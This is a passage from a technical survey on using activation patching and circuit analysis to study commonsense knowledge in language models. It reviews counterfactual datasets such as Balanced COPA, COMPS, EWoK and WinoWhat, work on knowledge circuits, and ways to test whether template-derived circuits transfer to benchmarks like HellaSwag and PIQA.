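Here a(T) is the model's preference for a target regardless of context, perhaps because the target is a common word. b(C) is the amount by which a context raises both targets equally, and f(T, C) is whatever depends on the combination. b(C) cancels within each bracket because both scores share a context. The difference a(T1) − a(T2) is the same in both brackets, so subtracting one bracket from the other removes it too. This leaves

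I = f(T1, C1) − f(T2, C1) − f(T1, C2) + f(T2, C2)

Activation patching already uses this quantity. If C1 is the base input and C2 the counterfactual input, the brackets are the two logit differences, and I is the denominator of the rescaled patching effect.

Yamakoshi and colleagues' weak criterion for Winograd pairs is equivalent to I > 0. Patching normally requires their strict criterion, which is that the first bracket is positive and the second is negative.

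### A cup that breaks or bounces

For example, an experimenter could give a model the text "The cup was made of glass. When it hit the floor it" and compare the logits of "broke" and "bounced" as the next word. The second context replaces "glass" with "rubber". A model might give these hypothetical logits:

| Material | "broke" | "bounced" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Rubber | 13 | 14 | −1 |

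The interaction score is 4 − (−1) = 5. The two differences average 1.5, so the model favors "broke" on average, and the material shifts the difference 2.5 above or below that average. If some component added another 3 to "broke" in both contexts, the differences would be 7 and 2. The interaction score would still be 5, but the model would predict "broke" for the rubber cup too, so the experimenter would have to drop the pair.

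Before patching, the experimenter should check that the model's tokenizer gives "glass" and "rubber" the same number of tokens, and choose another material if it doesn't. "Broke" and "bounced" should each be a single token. If the tokenizer splits "bounced", the first piece could also begin unrelated words, so its logit would no longer measure only the answer.

Unlike the deciding word in most Winograd schemas, the material comes early enough for a left-to-right model to use it.

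Next, the experimenter checks that the model gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one in both contexts. The experimenter should also check how large those probabilities are, because the model may give higher probabilities to other words, such as "shattered" or "made". If "broke" and "bounced" each have a probability of 0.1%, their logit difference is weak evidence of what the model would write. A few people should also answer the item to confirm the intended answers, since some glass cups survive a fall.

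For a synonym control, the experimenter can replace "glass" with "ceramic". The answer is still "broke", so copying activations between these two versions should barely change the logit difference.

Neither this control nor the interaction score rules out word association. "Glass" often occurs near "broke", and "rubber" near "bounced". These associations are part of f(T, C), so they remain in the score. A stricter item mentions both materials in both contexts: "The cup was made of glass and the bowl was made of rubber. When the cup hit the floor it". The second context changes only the second "cup" to "bowl", so the model has to use the material of the object that fell. In half of the items, the first object should be the rubber one. Otherwise, the first object would always be the one that breaks, and patching couldn't separate its position from its fragility.

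The stricter item has its own drawback, because patching would also find the components that match each object to its material, which requires no physics. Changing a different word would again change what the experiment tests. If the glass cup lands on a pillow instead of the floor, "bounced" becomes the better answer, and the experiment tests how the model uses the surface instead of the material.

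### New premises for old answers

PIQA's tin can item would need a second goal for which the can is the right choice. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) added situations of this kind to COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, so that its wrong alternatives would also be right in some items. Each of COPA's 1,000 original items gives a premise and asks which of two events is its more plausible cause or effect. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024), which examines language models as authors of such items, notes that the wrong alternative is an event without a clear causal relation to the premise. COPA's original authors didn't have to supply a situation in which it would be right.

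Kavumba and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model trained only on the alternatives chose correctly 59.6% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. To remove this advantage, they gave each of the 500 training items a twin with the same alternatives and a new premise that makes the other alternative right. In one original item, a woman hums to herself because she is in a good mood, and the wrong alternative is that she is nervous. In the twin, the woman trembles. Each alternative is right in one item and wrong in the other, so a model that always prefers the same alternative gets one of the two items wrong.

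Adding the twins to the training data changed what BERT learned. After training on the original items, BERT scored 83.9% on test questions that a model could answer from the alternatives alone and 71.9% on the others. After training on the balanced set, it scored 74.7% on the first group and 74.4% on the second.

Five people with a background in language processing wrote the premises, so this kind of repair is feasible for a few hundred questions. On samples of 100 items, the majority vote of crowd workers was right 100% of the time for the original set and 97% for the balanced set. Agreement between workers was 0.97 for the original set and 0.80 for the balanced set, where 1 is perfect. Kavumba and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new items are a little tricky at first glance.

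The main problem for patching is that many of the new premises are completely different sentences. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reproduces a pair in which "My body cast a shadow over the grass" becomes "The garden looked well-groomed". The alternatives are that the sun was rising and that the grass was cut. Patching between these premises would change the topic, the grammar and the answer together. In a much closer pair, a woman tolerates her friend's difficult behaviour in one premise and no longer tolerates it in the other, but the negation makes the second premise longer.

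The answers are also whole sentences. Both alternatives for the humming woman begin with "She was", so an experimenter could compare the logits of "in" and "nervous" at the next position. But "in" could begin "in the kitchen" as well as "in a good mood", so its logit is a poor measure of what the model infers about her mood.

*Doing Good or Doing Right?* (2021) changes the question instead of the premise. Its dataset, BCOPA-CE, adds a new event to each of COPA's 500 test items, so that one option is a cause of the premise and the other is an effect. Switching which one the question asks for changes the answer but not the premise, which makes the inputs easy to align. However, the same switch flips the answer to every item. Patching would mostly find components that distinguish a request for a cause from a request for an effect, and would reveal less about how the model knows what causes a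 particular event, such as a person humming.

### Small edits by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test items rather than write a matching twin for every item. The edits usually change the right answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model counts as consistent only if it gets all of them right. The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets, each with 150 to 994 edited examples.

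The edits took one to three minutes each for most datasets. At that rate, an expert could edit 500 HellaSwag contexts in 8 to 25 hours, but the work would probably take longer because each new context has to make one of the three machine-written endings right. Many of these endings are nonsense in any context, so the expert would often have to write a new ending too.

MC-TACO, which covers everyday knowledge about time, is the closest of the ten datasets to WSC, HellaSwag and PIQA, none of which is included. One item describes Tom as a dissolute alcoholic and asks whether "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. The edited version says he keeps very healthy habits, which makes the answer unlikely. RoBERTa scored 38.0% on the original test and was consistent on only 8.0% of the contrast sets.

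Some edits would suit patching, such as replacing "worn" with "banned" in a question about whether pupils should wear uniforms. Others change much of the text, as when the expert replaced several phrases to turn a negative film review positive. An experimenter could keep only edits of equal length, but these would still change a different kind of information in each item.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write the edits without testing them on a model, because the results could bias the dataset towards that model's quirks. They are also sceptical of automatic rules, which can rephrase an item but can rarely change its answer. On four of the datasets, not including MC-TACO, researchers who hadn't written the edits answered at least 100 original items and the edited versions. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited versions.

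### True and false statements

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2021) wrote new items in pairs for *COM2SENSE*. The dataset has about 4,000 pairs, each with one true and one false statement that usually differ by one or a few words. In one pair, the true statement is that a mop is better than a broom for cleaning up spilled milk, and the false statement replaces the milk with cereal. Three annotators checked each statement. In a separate test on 100 pairs, workers' majority votes were right on both statements for 95% of the pairs.

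Com2Sense is closer to a circuit experiment than COPA is, because its answers, "true" and "false", are short and a single run gives both logits. But every item has the same two answers, so the components with the largest average effects may be those that turn a verdict into a word, as with answer letters.

An experimenter can avoid this for some pairs by cutting the statement short. After the milk or cereal lands on the floor, the text can stop at "it is better to clean with a", leaving "mop" and "broom" as the candidate next words. This gives two contexts and two targets, as in the cup example. It won't work for a pair in which a man who earns $1,500 a month can afford rent of $500 but not $3,000, because those figures don't have competing next words.

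Singh and colleagues also selected items that were difficult for models. They paid crowd workers extra for statements that a RoBERTa model misclassified and discarded any pair in which it classified both statements correctly. This made the benchmark harder, but a circuit study needs pairs in which the model classifies both statements correctly. After training, BERT-base classified 51.8% of the test statements correctly but got both statements right in only 12.9% of pairs, so it must have given both the same label in about 78% of pairs. The best model, UnifiedQA-3B, got both right in 51.3% of pairs. These models are from 2021 or earlier, so an experimenter would need to test a current model before deciding how many pairs are usable.

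### Concepts and their properties

In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) built a much larger set by varying the subject of a sentence. A model should give "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin". The set contains 49,280 such pairs and covers 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

People supplied the underlying facts. In an earlier study, 123 participants listed properties of everyday concepts. They left out many obvious ones, listing "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals, so researchers later filled in such gaps by hand.

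COMPS has only half of the two-by-two design. It compares one target across two contexts:

s(T1|C1) − s(T1|C2)

The model's general preference for "can fly" cancels, but b(C) doesn't, so the score also rises if "A robin" makes any statement about abilities more likely. Completing the design would require a property that penguins have and robins lack, ideally one that differs from "can fly" in a single word. "Can swim" might work, but many of the other pairs may not have such a property.

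The choice of wrong concept also affects difficulty. Misra and colleagues paired each concept with both unrelated and similar ones. For example, a zebra was paired with a horse to test the property of having stripes. The models were up to 25 points less accurate on the similar pairs. These pairs are more useful for patching because a zebra and a horse share most of their properties, so the effects of components that carry the shared properties should largely cancel.

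A second version of COMPS makes word association harder to use by introducing an invented word, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." A third version adds that a dax is a penguin and tests whether the model attributes flying to the wug or the dax. Both inputs then mention robins and penguins, similar to mentioning glass and rubber in both contexts. Many models did much worse with this distraction, and some larger ones fell below chance when the distracting sentence came just before the conclusion. The models in this study date from 2018 to 2021.

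### A dataset with the full design

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) uses two contexts and two targets in every item. Its templates cover 11 areas of knowledge, including social relations, materials and space. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left or right. If he turns left, the piano is on his right, and if he turns right, it is on his left.

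"Elements of World Knowledge" contains 4,374 items, made by filling 880 templates with five sets of names, objects and places. People's judgments agreed with the intended answers 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the best of 20 open models, Falcon 40B Instruct from 2023. The models averaged 86% on social interactions and 62% on spatial relations.

Ivanova and colleagues suggest using EWoK to find circuits for particular concepts, and many of its items look suitable. The targets are sentences, but they often share an opening. In the piano item, both begin with "The piano is", so an experimenter can add those words to each context and compare "left" with "right". In another template, the contexts describe someone's item as a fabric or a liquid, and the targets differ after "can", where one has "fold" and the other has "pour". Items that use "not" in only one context are less convenient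 because the tokens of the two contexts don't line up.

EWoK's accuracy score doesn't show whether a model meets the requirements for patching. It gives half a point for each of two comparisons:

s(T1|C1) > s(T1|C2) and s(T2|C2) > s(T2|C1)

Suppose T1 scores −1 after C1 and −2 after C2, while T2 scores −5 after C1 and −4 after C2. Each target scores higher after its matching context, so the model gets the full point. But T1 scores higher than T2 in both contexts, so the model would choose T1 both times. An experimenter has to rescore the items by comparing the two targets within each context.

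Some templates test little more than the meanings of words. If Ali likes one object less than another, he prefers the other by definition. Other items become implausible when the program fills in the blanks. One says that a cooler is inside a car and that Chao can't see it, but a cooler is large and cars have windows. The template would be reasonable for a small object in a closed box. People can also misjudge a valid item. Many accepted that a bakery north of Chao would be south of him after he turned around.

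### Winograd schemas with the blank at the end

*WinoWhat* rewords the sentences in WinoGrande's validation set so that the blank comes last. A left-to-right model can then read the rest of the sentence before it chooses between the two options, and the experimenter doesn't need to add a question.

Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, proposed versions of each sentence, and the researchers chose the best. They had to correct 433 by hand, more than a third of the final set. They removed 82 of the 1,267 originals because of problems such as grammatical errors. In a sample of 100 reworded sentences, all three annotators accepted 85.

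Every model the researchers tested on the full validation set did worse on the new version. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, Llama 2 7B from 69% to 58%, and Gemma 2 9B from 74% to 68%. Gemma 2 27B fell from 66% to 56%, and its 66% on the original sentences was already far below the 83.7% its developers had reported. The researchers attribute the losses to reliance on artifacts or memorization, although they found little sign in their own tests that memorization mattered.

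A change in scoring may also explain part of the drop. For the original sentences, the standard method fills the blank with each option and scores the words after it, which are the same for both options. For the reworded sentences, the method scores the options themselves, so a model's general preference for one name or noun affects the answer. The study suggests that its own scoring better measures whether a model resolves the blank.

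The interaction score would remove this preference, but it requires both twins, and some WinoGrande sentences have no twin. The researchers also reworded the sentences one at a time, so twins that originally differed by a word may now differ in several places. An experimenter could restore the match by taking one reworded sentence and changing only its deciding word.

The study does help group questions by the knowledge they require. GPT-4o labelled each sentence as physical, social, numerical, temporal or spatial, using more than one label where needed. Its labels agreed reasonably well with a person's on 100 sentences (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). "Physical" is a broad label, since it could cover both pouring water and dropping a cup.

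Language models have also written new schemas. WSC+ (2024) contains 3,026 generated sentences, and EvoGrad (2024) uses human annotation, ChatGPT and a dictionary database to alter existing schemas. Generating pairs could make it much less work to build a set large enough for patching, but judging by the number of corrections in WinoWhat, people would probably still need to check them. Ivanova and colleagues add that language models may find text written by a language model easier to process, which could inflate their scores.

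| Dataset | What changes between inputs | Size | Human check | Main obstacle to patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced COPA (2019) | The premise, often entirely | 500 new twins | 97% accuracy in a sample of 100 | Different wording and length, long answers |
| Contrast sets (2020) | Any small edit | 150 to 994 edited examples per dataset | Similar accuracy to the originals on most of four sets | Mixed kinds of edits |
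| Com2Sense (2021) | Usually one or a few words | About 4,000 pairs | 95% of 100 pairs | Same two answers throughout, items chosen to fool a model |
| COMPS (2022) | The concept | 49,280 pairs | People supplied the facts | Only one target |
| EWoK (2024) | A word, a negation or the order of two names | 4,374 items | 95% accuracy | Some items need cutting or realigning |
| WinoWhat (2025) | The deciding word, where a twin exists | About 1,200 sentences | Three annotators accepted 85 of 100 | Missing or mismatched twins |

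### Stories about what people believe

Prakash and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, they created new stories because existing benchmarks lacked the counterfactual pairs that causal analysis requires. In their dataset, CausalToM, two characters each change the state of an object, for example by filling a bottle and a cup with different drinks. The story specifies whether one character can see what the other does, and the question is what a character believes an object contains.

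This structure lets an experimenter change one part of a story at a time, such as a name, a drink or what a character can see. The answers are short, and the same procedure, finding out who did what and who saw it, works for every story. The stories require very little knowledge of how people usually behave. In that respect, CausalToM solves the experimental problem by removing much of what makes social situations hard to predict.

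Models are also more likely to answer correctly when the stories are simple. Hanna and colleagues looked for the circuits behind ten language tasks in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They left out social reasoning because language models are generally poor at it. To test world knowledge, they had the models name capital cities, a task with single correct answers and ready-made counterfactuals.

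### What the rebuilt questions leave out

A rebuilt dataset can contain many prompts but test very few facts. With 50 objects and ten pairs of materials, the cup template produces 500 pairs, but all concern whether something breaks or bounces. A circuit that works on them may be a circuit for fragility, in which case there would be no reason to expect it to work on questions about spilled milk. EWoK is broader, but about a quarter of its items concern the properties of agents, such as what a person prefers, while only 75 concern physical dynamics such as rolling and sliding.

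Templates also introduce regularities that the original questions didn't have. If "broke" and "bounced" are the only answers and the experimenter scores them by probability, a component that recognises the template and makes both words more likely could look important. If the prompt includes solved examples, the model can also learn that only two answers are possible. The experimenter could reduce these risks by using several answer pairs, such as "cracked" and "rolled", and by testing the circuit on a template that wasn't used to find it.

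Details that should make no difference can affect the results. For two of the models that Ivanova and colleagues tested, scores differed by 7 points between versions of EWoK that had the same templates but different names, objects and places. A circuit found with one version should therefore be tested on at least one other. Filling in the templates also produces some text that people would be unlikely to write, and a model may not process it as it would an ordinary sentence.

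Keeping only the pairs that a model gets right makes the set less representative again. A simple word-similarity baseline adds up the vectors representing each word and checks which context is more similar to the target. Across EWoK's areas and versions, models did better where this baseline did better, while people's accuracy showed no such pattern. The baseline scored only 39% overall, so word similarity can't solve the dataset. But if the pattern also holds for individual items, the pairs that pass the filter will be those where word association helps most. An experimenter can check this by comparing the word-similarity scores of the pairs that passed and failed.

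For many commonsense questions, no small edit changes the answer. In PIQA's item about setting the clocks in a house, it is hard to find a one-word change to the goal that would make the solar clock a better solution than digital clocks. To make the other answer correct in Balanced COPA, a writer had to replace the shadow with a well-groomed garden, which is a different situation. Questions that convert easily tend to depend on one property of one object, and models may have the simplest mechanisms for these questions.

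Researchers can test how much this selection matters by returning to the original benchmark. Removing the components they found with rebuilt questions should lower accuracy on original questions that require the same knowledge and leave it about the same on others. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar check when they tested the heads they had found with letter puzzles on established logic benchmarks. For HellaSwag or PIQA, researchers would first have to label the questions by the knowledge they require, using finer categories than "physical" or "social".

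## What has been localized with rebuilt and templated items

Researchers have to use controlled items to find a set of components before they can check whether that set matters on HellaSwag or PIQA. The results closest to everyday knowledge come from short templated statements, each testing one fact about one thing.

### Capital cities

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for their ten tasks in five models. Five of the tasks are formal, testing grammar, word forms and word meanings, and five are functional, testing what speakers do with language, such as reasoning or recalling facts. This division comes from earlier work by cognitive scientists, who class common sense as world knowledge, along with encyclopedic facts.

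Only one of the functional tasks, naming capital cities, clearly tests world knowledge. Given "France, whose capital,", the model should continue with "Paris". Indirect object identification may also draw on the knowledge that people don't give things to themselves, but a model can solve it by keeping track of who is in the scene. In the other three tasks, the model must identify which object is in a box, what colour an object in the prompt has, or which years come after a given year. The prompt contains the answers to the box and colour tasks.

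Hanna and colleagues give two general conditions for their choice of tasks, though they don't discuss any commonsense benchmark. A task has to fit the circuit framework, which makes it hard to craft, and the model has to be able to solve it. The capital-city task meets both conditions. The five models named the right capital 93% to 97% of the time, and replacing "France" with "Italy" gives a counterfactual input whose answer is "Rome".

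For each task, they ran EAP-IG on 500 examples and took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. On average, the circuits ranged from 0.71% of a model's connections for verb agreement to at least 3% for the colours of objects, and the circuit for capitals was among the smaller. When they selected whole heads and MLP layers instead of connections, the circuits took up about a quarter of the model.

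The circuits were compared by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well a circuit found for one task performs another.

| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
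| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

An overlap of 0.11 means that two circuits of the same size share about a fifth of their connections. Two random circuits that each contain 1% of a model would share only about 1% of theirs, so the tasks have something in common. All the circuits include every MLP layer, and most of the connections common to all ten tasks run between MLP layers. Removing these common connections cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

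The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming a capital's country overlap much more, at 0.43. If the two circuits are the same size, they share 60% of their connections. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, these two formed a cluster separate from both the formal tasks and the other functional ones. The models may have machinery for recalling facts in general, or only for geography. Testing a fact that isn't geographical, such as the colour of a fruit, would help decide which.

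The counterfactual also leaves out how the model determines what the question requires. Both prompts call for a capital, so the circuit shows only how a model gets from France to Paris once that relation is given. PIQA's pillow question doesn't state which properties matter. The model has to infer that the object must hold air and stay soft, and a circuit for capitals has no counterpart to this step.

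### The colour of a fruit

Some templated relations are closer to common sense. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, assembled a dataset of 47 relations. Eight are commonsense relations, including the colour of the inside of a fruit and where people with a given job work. They found that for many relations, though not all, one linear formula approximates how a model gets from the subject to the answer:

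o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the model's internal state at the subject, o is the state from which it predicts the answer, and W and b are the same for every subject of that relation. If the formula holds for fruit colours, the same W and b that turn "kiwi" into "green" also turn "banana" into "white". The colour is then available in a simple form at the fruit's name. The formula doesn't show which heads and MLP layers put it there.

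Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, used the same data to look for those components, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They went through the connections in order, set each one to zero, and measured

S(e) = log p(answer) − log p(answer without connection e)

If the loss was below a threshold, they deleted the connection permanently. They built each circuit from statements the model completed correctly, then tested it alone on those statements and on new ones. A prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the ten most likely next tokens.

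| Relation | Circuit, statements used to build it | Full model, new statements | Circuit, new statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside colour of a fruit | 20% | 93% | 13% |
| Category of an object | 68% | 64% | 52% |
| Work location | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Country of a landmark | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Language of a country | 100% | 16% | 75% |
| Average of 14 relations | 73% | 44% | 47% |

The averages support Yao and colleagues' claim that less than 10% of the model retains over 70% of its performance. The first three rows are the commonsense relations, and the result for fruit is the worst in the study. The fruit circuit failed on 80% of the statements used to build it, so poor generalization alone does not explain the result. The circuit is missing most of what the model uses to recall fruit colours.

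The deletion procedure may be responsible. Each deletion can slightly lower the log-probability of the right colour, and these drops add up. If 300 deletions each lower it by 0.01, the total drop is 3, which makes the colour about 20 times less likely. A relation that depends on many weak connections would be affected most. Zeroing can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the fact, because components rarely output zero in normal use. Hanna and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer activations from a counterfactual input.

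The sample is also small. The dataset has only 374 examples for all eight commonsense relations, and GPT-2 got 240 of them right. That leaves an average of 30 correct examples per relation, which the researchers had to split between building and testing.

The high scores need as much caution as the low ones. The circuit for the language of a country gave the right answer far more often than the full model did. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components interfere in the full model. However, a circuit could also score well by ranking the same ten common languages at the top for every country. Random circuits of the same size scored 0%, so the circuits do contain something specific to the relation, but this could be the type of answer rather than the individual facts. Measuring the logit of "French" minus the logit of "German" for France would help distinguish these possibilities.

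The model may combine the type of answer and the specific fact from different attention heads. For example, given "The official language of France is", one head attends to "language" and outputs words related to it. Another attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". When the researchers removed the second kind of head, the model gave more probability to "Italian", "English" and "Spanish", which are still languages. When they removed the first kind, it gave more probability to words such as "a" and "that".

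Zeroing can reveal the head that reads "language", which a comparison between France and Italy would mostly miss, so the two approaches complement each other. Neither applies directly to a question in which no word names the relation.

Yao and colleagues also found that some heads serve several relations. One late head appears in the circuits for the country of a city, the birthplace suggested by a name, and the language of a country. They list different heads for work location. This suggests that heads specialize by subject matter, but the evidence is weak because they list only a few prominent heads per relation. If this pattern holds more widely, researchers would do better to group benchmark questions by topic than to look for one commonsense circuit.

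Solved examples in the prompt can change which heads matter. Yao and colleagues studied statements that the model completed correctly only after seeing an example. New heads then appeared in the circuit and attended mainly to the example. On statements about whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas, removing these heads lowered performance from 79% to 53%, while removing random heads lowered it to 71%. Evaluators often put solved examples before benchmark questions, so a researcher who runs patching experiments on such prompts could mistake heads that copy the pattern of the examples for heads that store knowledge about substances.

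The models in this study are now old, but later work has used its approach. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) uses knowledge circuits to study false statements by language models. It also cites work that tracks the circuits through further training and work that uses them to guide knowledge editing.

### Directions for possible and impossible events

Common sense includes knowing which events are likely and which can't happen. Boiling an egg in a saucepan is probable, in a coffee machine improbable, and in a freezer impossible. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori and colleagues (2025) found directions in the internal states of several language models that separate such categories. They report that these directions classify sentences more reliably than earlier studies had suggested models could.

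A simple way to get a direction is to subtract one average state from another:

v = average state for impossible events − average state for improbable events

The experimenter can then multiply a new sentence's state by v, number by number, and add up the results. A high total means the sentence is closer to the impossible events. This method requires no answer letters or competing next words, so it could be applied to the endings in HellaSwag without rewriting them.

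Finding a direction shows what information is present at some layer and how the model encodes it, whereas finding a set of heads shows which parts of the network produce or move information, often without revealing what the information is. Twenty heads and five MLP layers could each contribute a little to the same direction v, and a single head could write along v for one input sentence and along an unrelated direction for the next.

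As with Wong and colleagues' probes, only an intervention can show whether the model uses the direction. If moving the freezer sentence's representation along v towards "improbable" made the model continue as if the egg had cooked, that would show that the direction has a causal role.

Learned directions can depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) compared activation patching with directions learned by distributed alignment search. They trained each direction on templated sentences and tested it on sentences with a different template and entirely new vocabulary. The learned directions did not generalize to the new sentences, while patching gave consistent results on both sets. Directions learned within the outputs of single attention heads agreed better with patching but still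 scored lower on the new sentences.

Their sentences tested grammar, and a difference between averages involves no such training, so the result doesn't count directly against the plausibility directions. But it does suggest testing v on improbable events that are worded as oddly as the impossible ones. If every impossible event in a dataset pairs words unusually, v may encode how unexpected the wording is, and this test would help to separate that from impossibility.

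### Syllogisms with familiar content

World knowledge can also interfere with a model's answer. In a valid syllogism, the conclusion follows from the form of the premises, whatever the words mean. "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" should end with "C". Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found a circuit that handles this form by suppressing B, the term that links the two premises. They also found that when familiar words replaced the letters, additional attention heads that carry commonsense knowledge interfered with the circuit.

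For example, one syllogism might have the premises that all fish are swimmers and all swimmers are mammals. The valid conclusion is that all fish are mammals, but what a model has learned about fish may make it less likely to give this answer. The syllogism differs from its letter version only in the knowledge it involves, so comparing the two can identify heads that contribute this knowledge. Most of the templates for capitals and fruit lack this control because they test only knowledge.

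Commonsense benchmarks can't replace their content words with symbols, because the answers depend on what those words mean. If "trash bag" and "tin can" become X and Y, PIQA's pillow question has no answer. In the syllogisms, knowledge also competes with another procedure, and the interfering heads may respond to the association between "fish" and "mammals" without representing that fish aren't mammals. On PIQA, the model would have to use its knowledge to reach the answer, and it might do so through other heads.

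### From templates to natural sentences

All these findings come from texts that researchers designed, so the next question is whether such circuits also work on text that wasn't written for an experiment.

Kumon and Yanaka did this for a point of grammar. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" stands for the person the teacher liked, and the place after "liked" is empty. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. If "that" replaces "who", the gap must be filled with a word such as "her". They built minimal pairs of this kind for seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the man that the boss scared".

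They patched activations between the two sentences in a pair and measured the change in the odds of the right next word, much as Yamakoshi and colleagues had done with Winograd schemas. In Pythia 1B, the same three middle-layer heads stood out across the constructions. Control sentences about capital cities gave a different pattern. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models from 2025 also had a localized mechanism shared across constructions.

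Kumon and Yanaka then repeated the patching on naturally occurring sentences and observed the same trend. This suggests that the three heads respond to a real feature of English and not just to the wording of the templates, although they describe the natural set as small.

Fillers and gaps are a favourable case, however, because the relation between "who" and the empty place is the same whether the sentence is about teachers or customers, and a researcher can recognise the construction in ordinary text from its grammar. A researcher can't tell from the grammar of a HellaSwag context whether it tests knowledge of fragile objects. Even if a researcher finds a context that does, the right answer may also depend on what the person is holding, where it falls and what the video caption is likely to describe next.

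In the same study, Kumon and Yanaka also tested the words "any" and "ever", which English allows in certain contexts, such as after "no" or "if", but not in most plain statements. They found no single mechanism shared by the eight contexts they tested, because the components that mattered most differed between contexts. They suggest that the model has to combine grammar with the meaning of words such as "no", "if" and "only", which varies from one context to the next. Commonsense questions vary much more in meaning, so there is little reason to expect a circuit for one kind of question to work for all of them.

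### Testing transfer to a benchmark

Cross-task faithfulness is the most direct measure of transfer. An experimenter uses templates to find a circuit, then calculates its faithfulness on benchmark questions, using counterfactual versions of those questions for the ablation. A score near 1 would mean that the template circuit is enough to answer the benchmark questions.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) made this kind of comparison for arithmetic in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* They tested five models with up to 8 billion parameters on templated expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" and on GSM-Plus, a set of school word problems. GSM-Plus includes versions of its problems with different numbers, which they used as counterfactuals. Few commonsense benchmarks include variants that are as convenient for this purpose.

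In the templated tasks, circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" behaved similarly, although the prompts share almost no symbols. When the model only had to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, it used a noticeably different circuit. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on the required operation than on the wording, as it must for a template to be useful.

The results for the word problems are less clear. Their circuits fell between those for calculating and those for converting expressions into words or symbols, which makes sense because solving a word problem requires turning a story into an expression before calculating. But the models had to answer immediately and got only 11% to 37% of the problems right, so some of the circuits may describe failed attempts. Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy weakens any conclusion about mathematical reasoning.

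Circuit size was another source of error. When each circuit contained the top 2.5% of connections, a circuit for spelling out expressions could also do some of the calculation. This apparent transfer shrank when each circuit was the smallest that reached 85% faithfulness. The larger circuit probably included connections that the spelling task didn't need. A transfer test should therefore use small circuits and compare them with circuits of the same size from unrelated tasks.

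Cross-task faithfulness usually can't be measured on HellaSwag and PIQA because it requires counterfactual questions. Without them, the experimenter can still remove the components and check whether accuracy falls, or scale their outputs by a factor such as 1.2 and check whether accuracy rises. Both tests work with scores for full endings, so the experimenter doesn't have to turn the questions into a choice between letters.

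To validate their three heads, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested Pythia 1B on BLiMP, which measures whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. Larger factors improved or maintained accuracy on fillers and gaps, and the gains extended to kinds of gap that the original pairs hadn't included. Performance also improved on a test of logical inference designed to detect grammatical shortcuts.

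This evidence is weaker than the test on natural sentences in one respect, because the researchers generated their own pairs by extending the scripts that produced BLiMP, with a vocabulary from the same source. Success on BLiMP therefore shows transfer to other templates, not to ordinary text. Accuracy also rose on several unrelated points of grammar, including the rules for "any" and "ever". Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the heads may track the hierarchical structure of sentences in general. If they had not tested those other categories, the heads would have looked more specialized than they are.

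A comparable test for everyday knowledge could start with the glass and rubber cups:

1. Find the components that distinguish "broke" from "bounced", and confirm them with new objects and a second template.
2. Search HellaSwag and PIQA for questions that depend on whether something is fragile, and match them with questions of similar length, topic and difficulty that don't.
3. Set aside questions that the model answers correctly without the context or goal.
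4. Remove the components and measure how much accuracy falls on each group.
5. Repeat the removal with random components of the same kind and from the same layers.

If the components have a role outside the template, accuracy should fall mainly on the questions about fragile things.

The main practical difficulty is finding enough questions. If one in 200 HellaSwag validation questions depended on knowledge of fragility, there would be about 50. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 50 questions is nearly 6 points, so a 5-point drop could easily be chance. Experimenters can get more information from the same questions by measuring how far the right ending's score drops relative to that of the best wrong ending, which can reveal a weakened preference even when the model's answer stays the same.

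Removal and cross-task faithfulness can also legitimately give different results. A model might need the fragility components to predict what happens to a falling vase, and others to work out from a long caption that the vase is falling. The template circuit alone would then have a faithfulness close to 0 because it lacks the components that process the caption, but removing it would still make the model get the answer wrong. Removal is therefore the fairer first test for a circuit from a short template, and a low faithfulness would show how much of the computation for the original question the template had left out.
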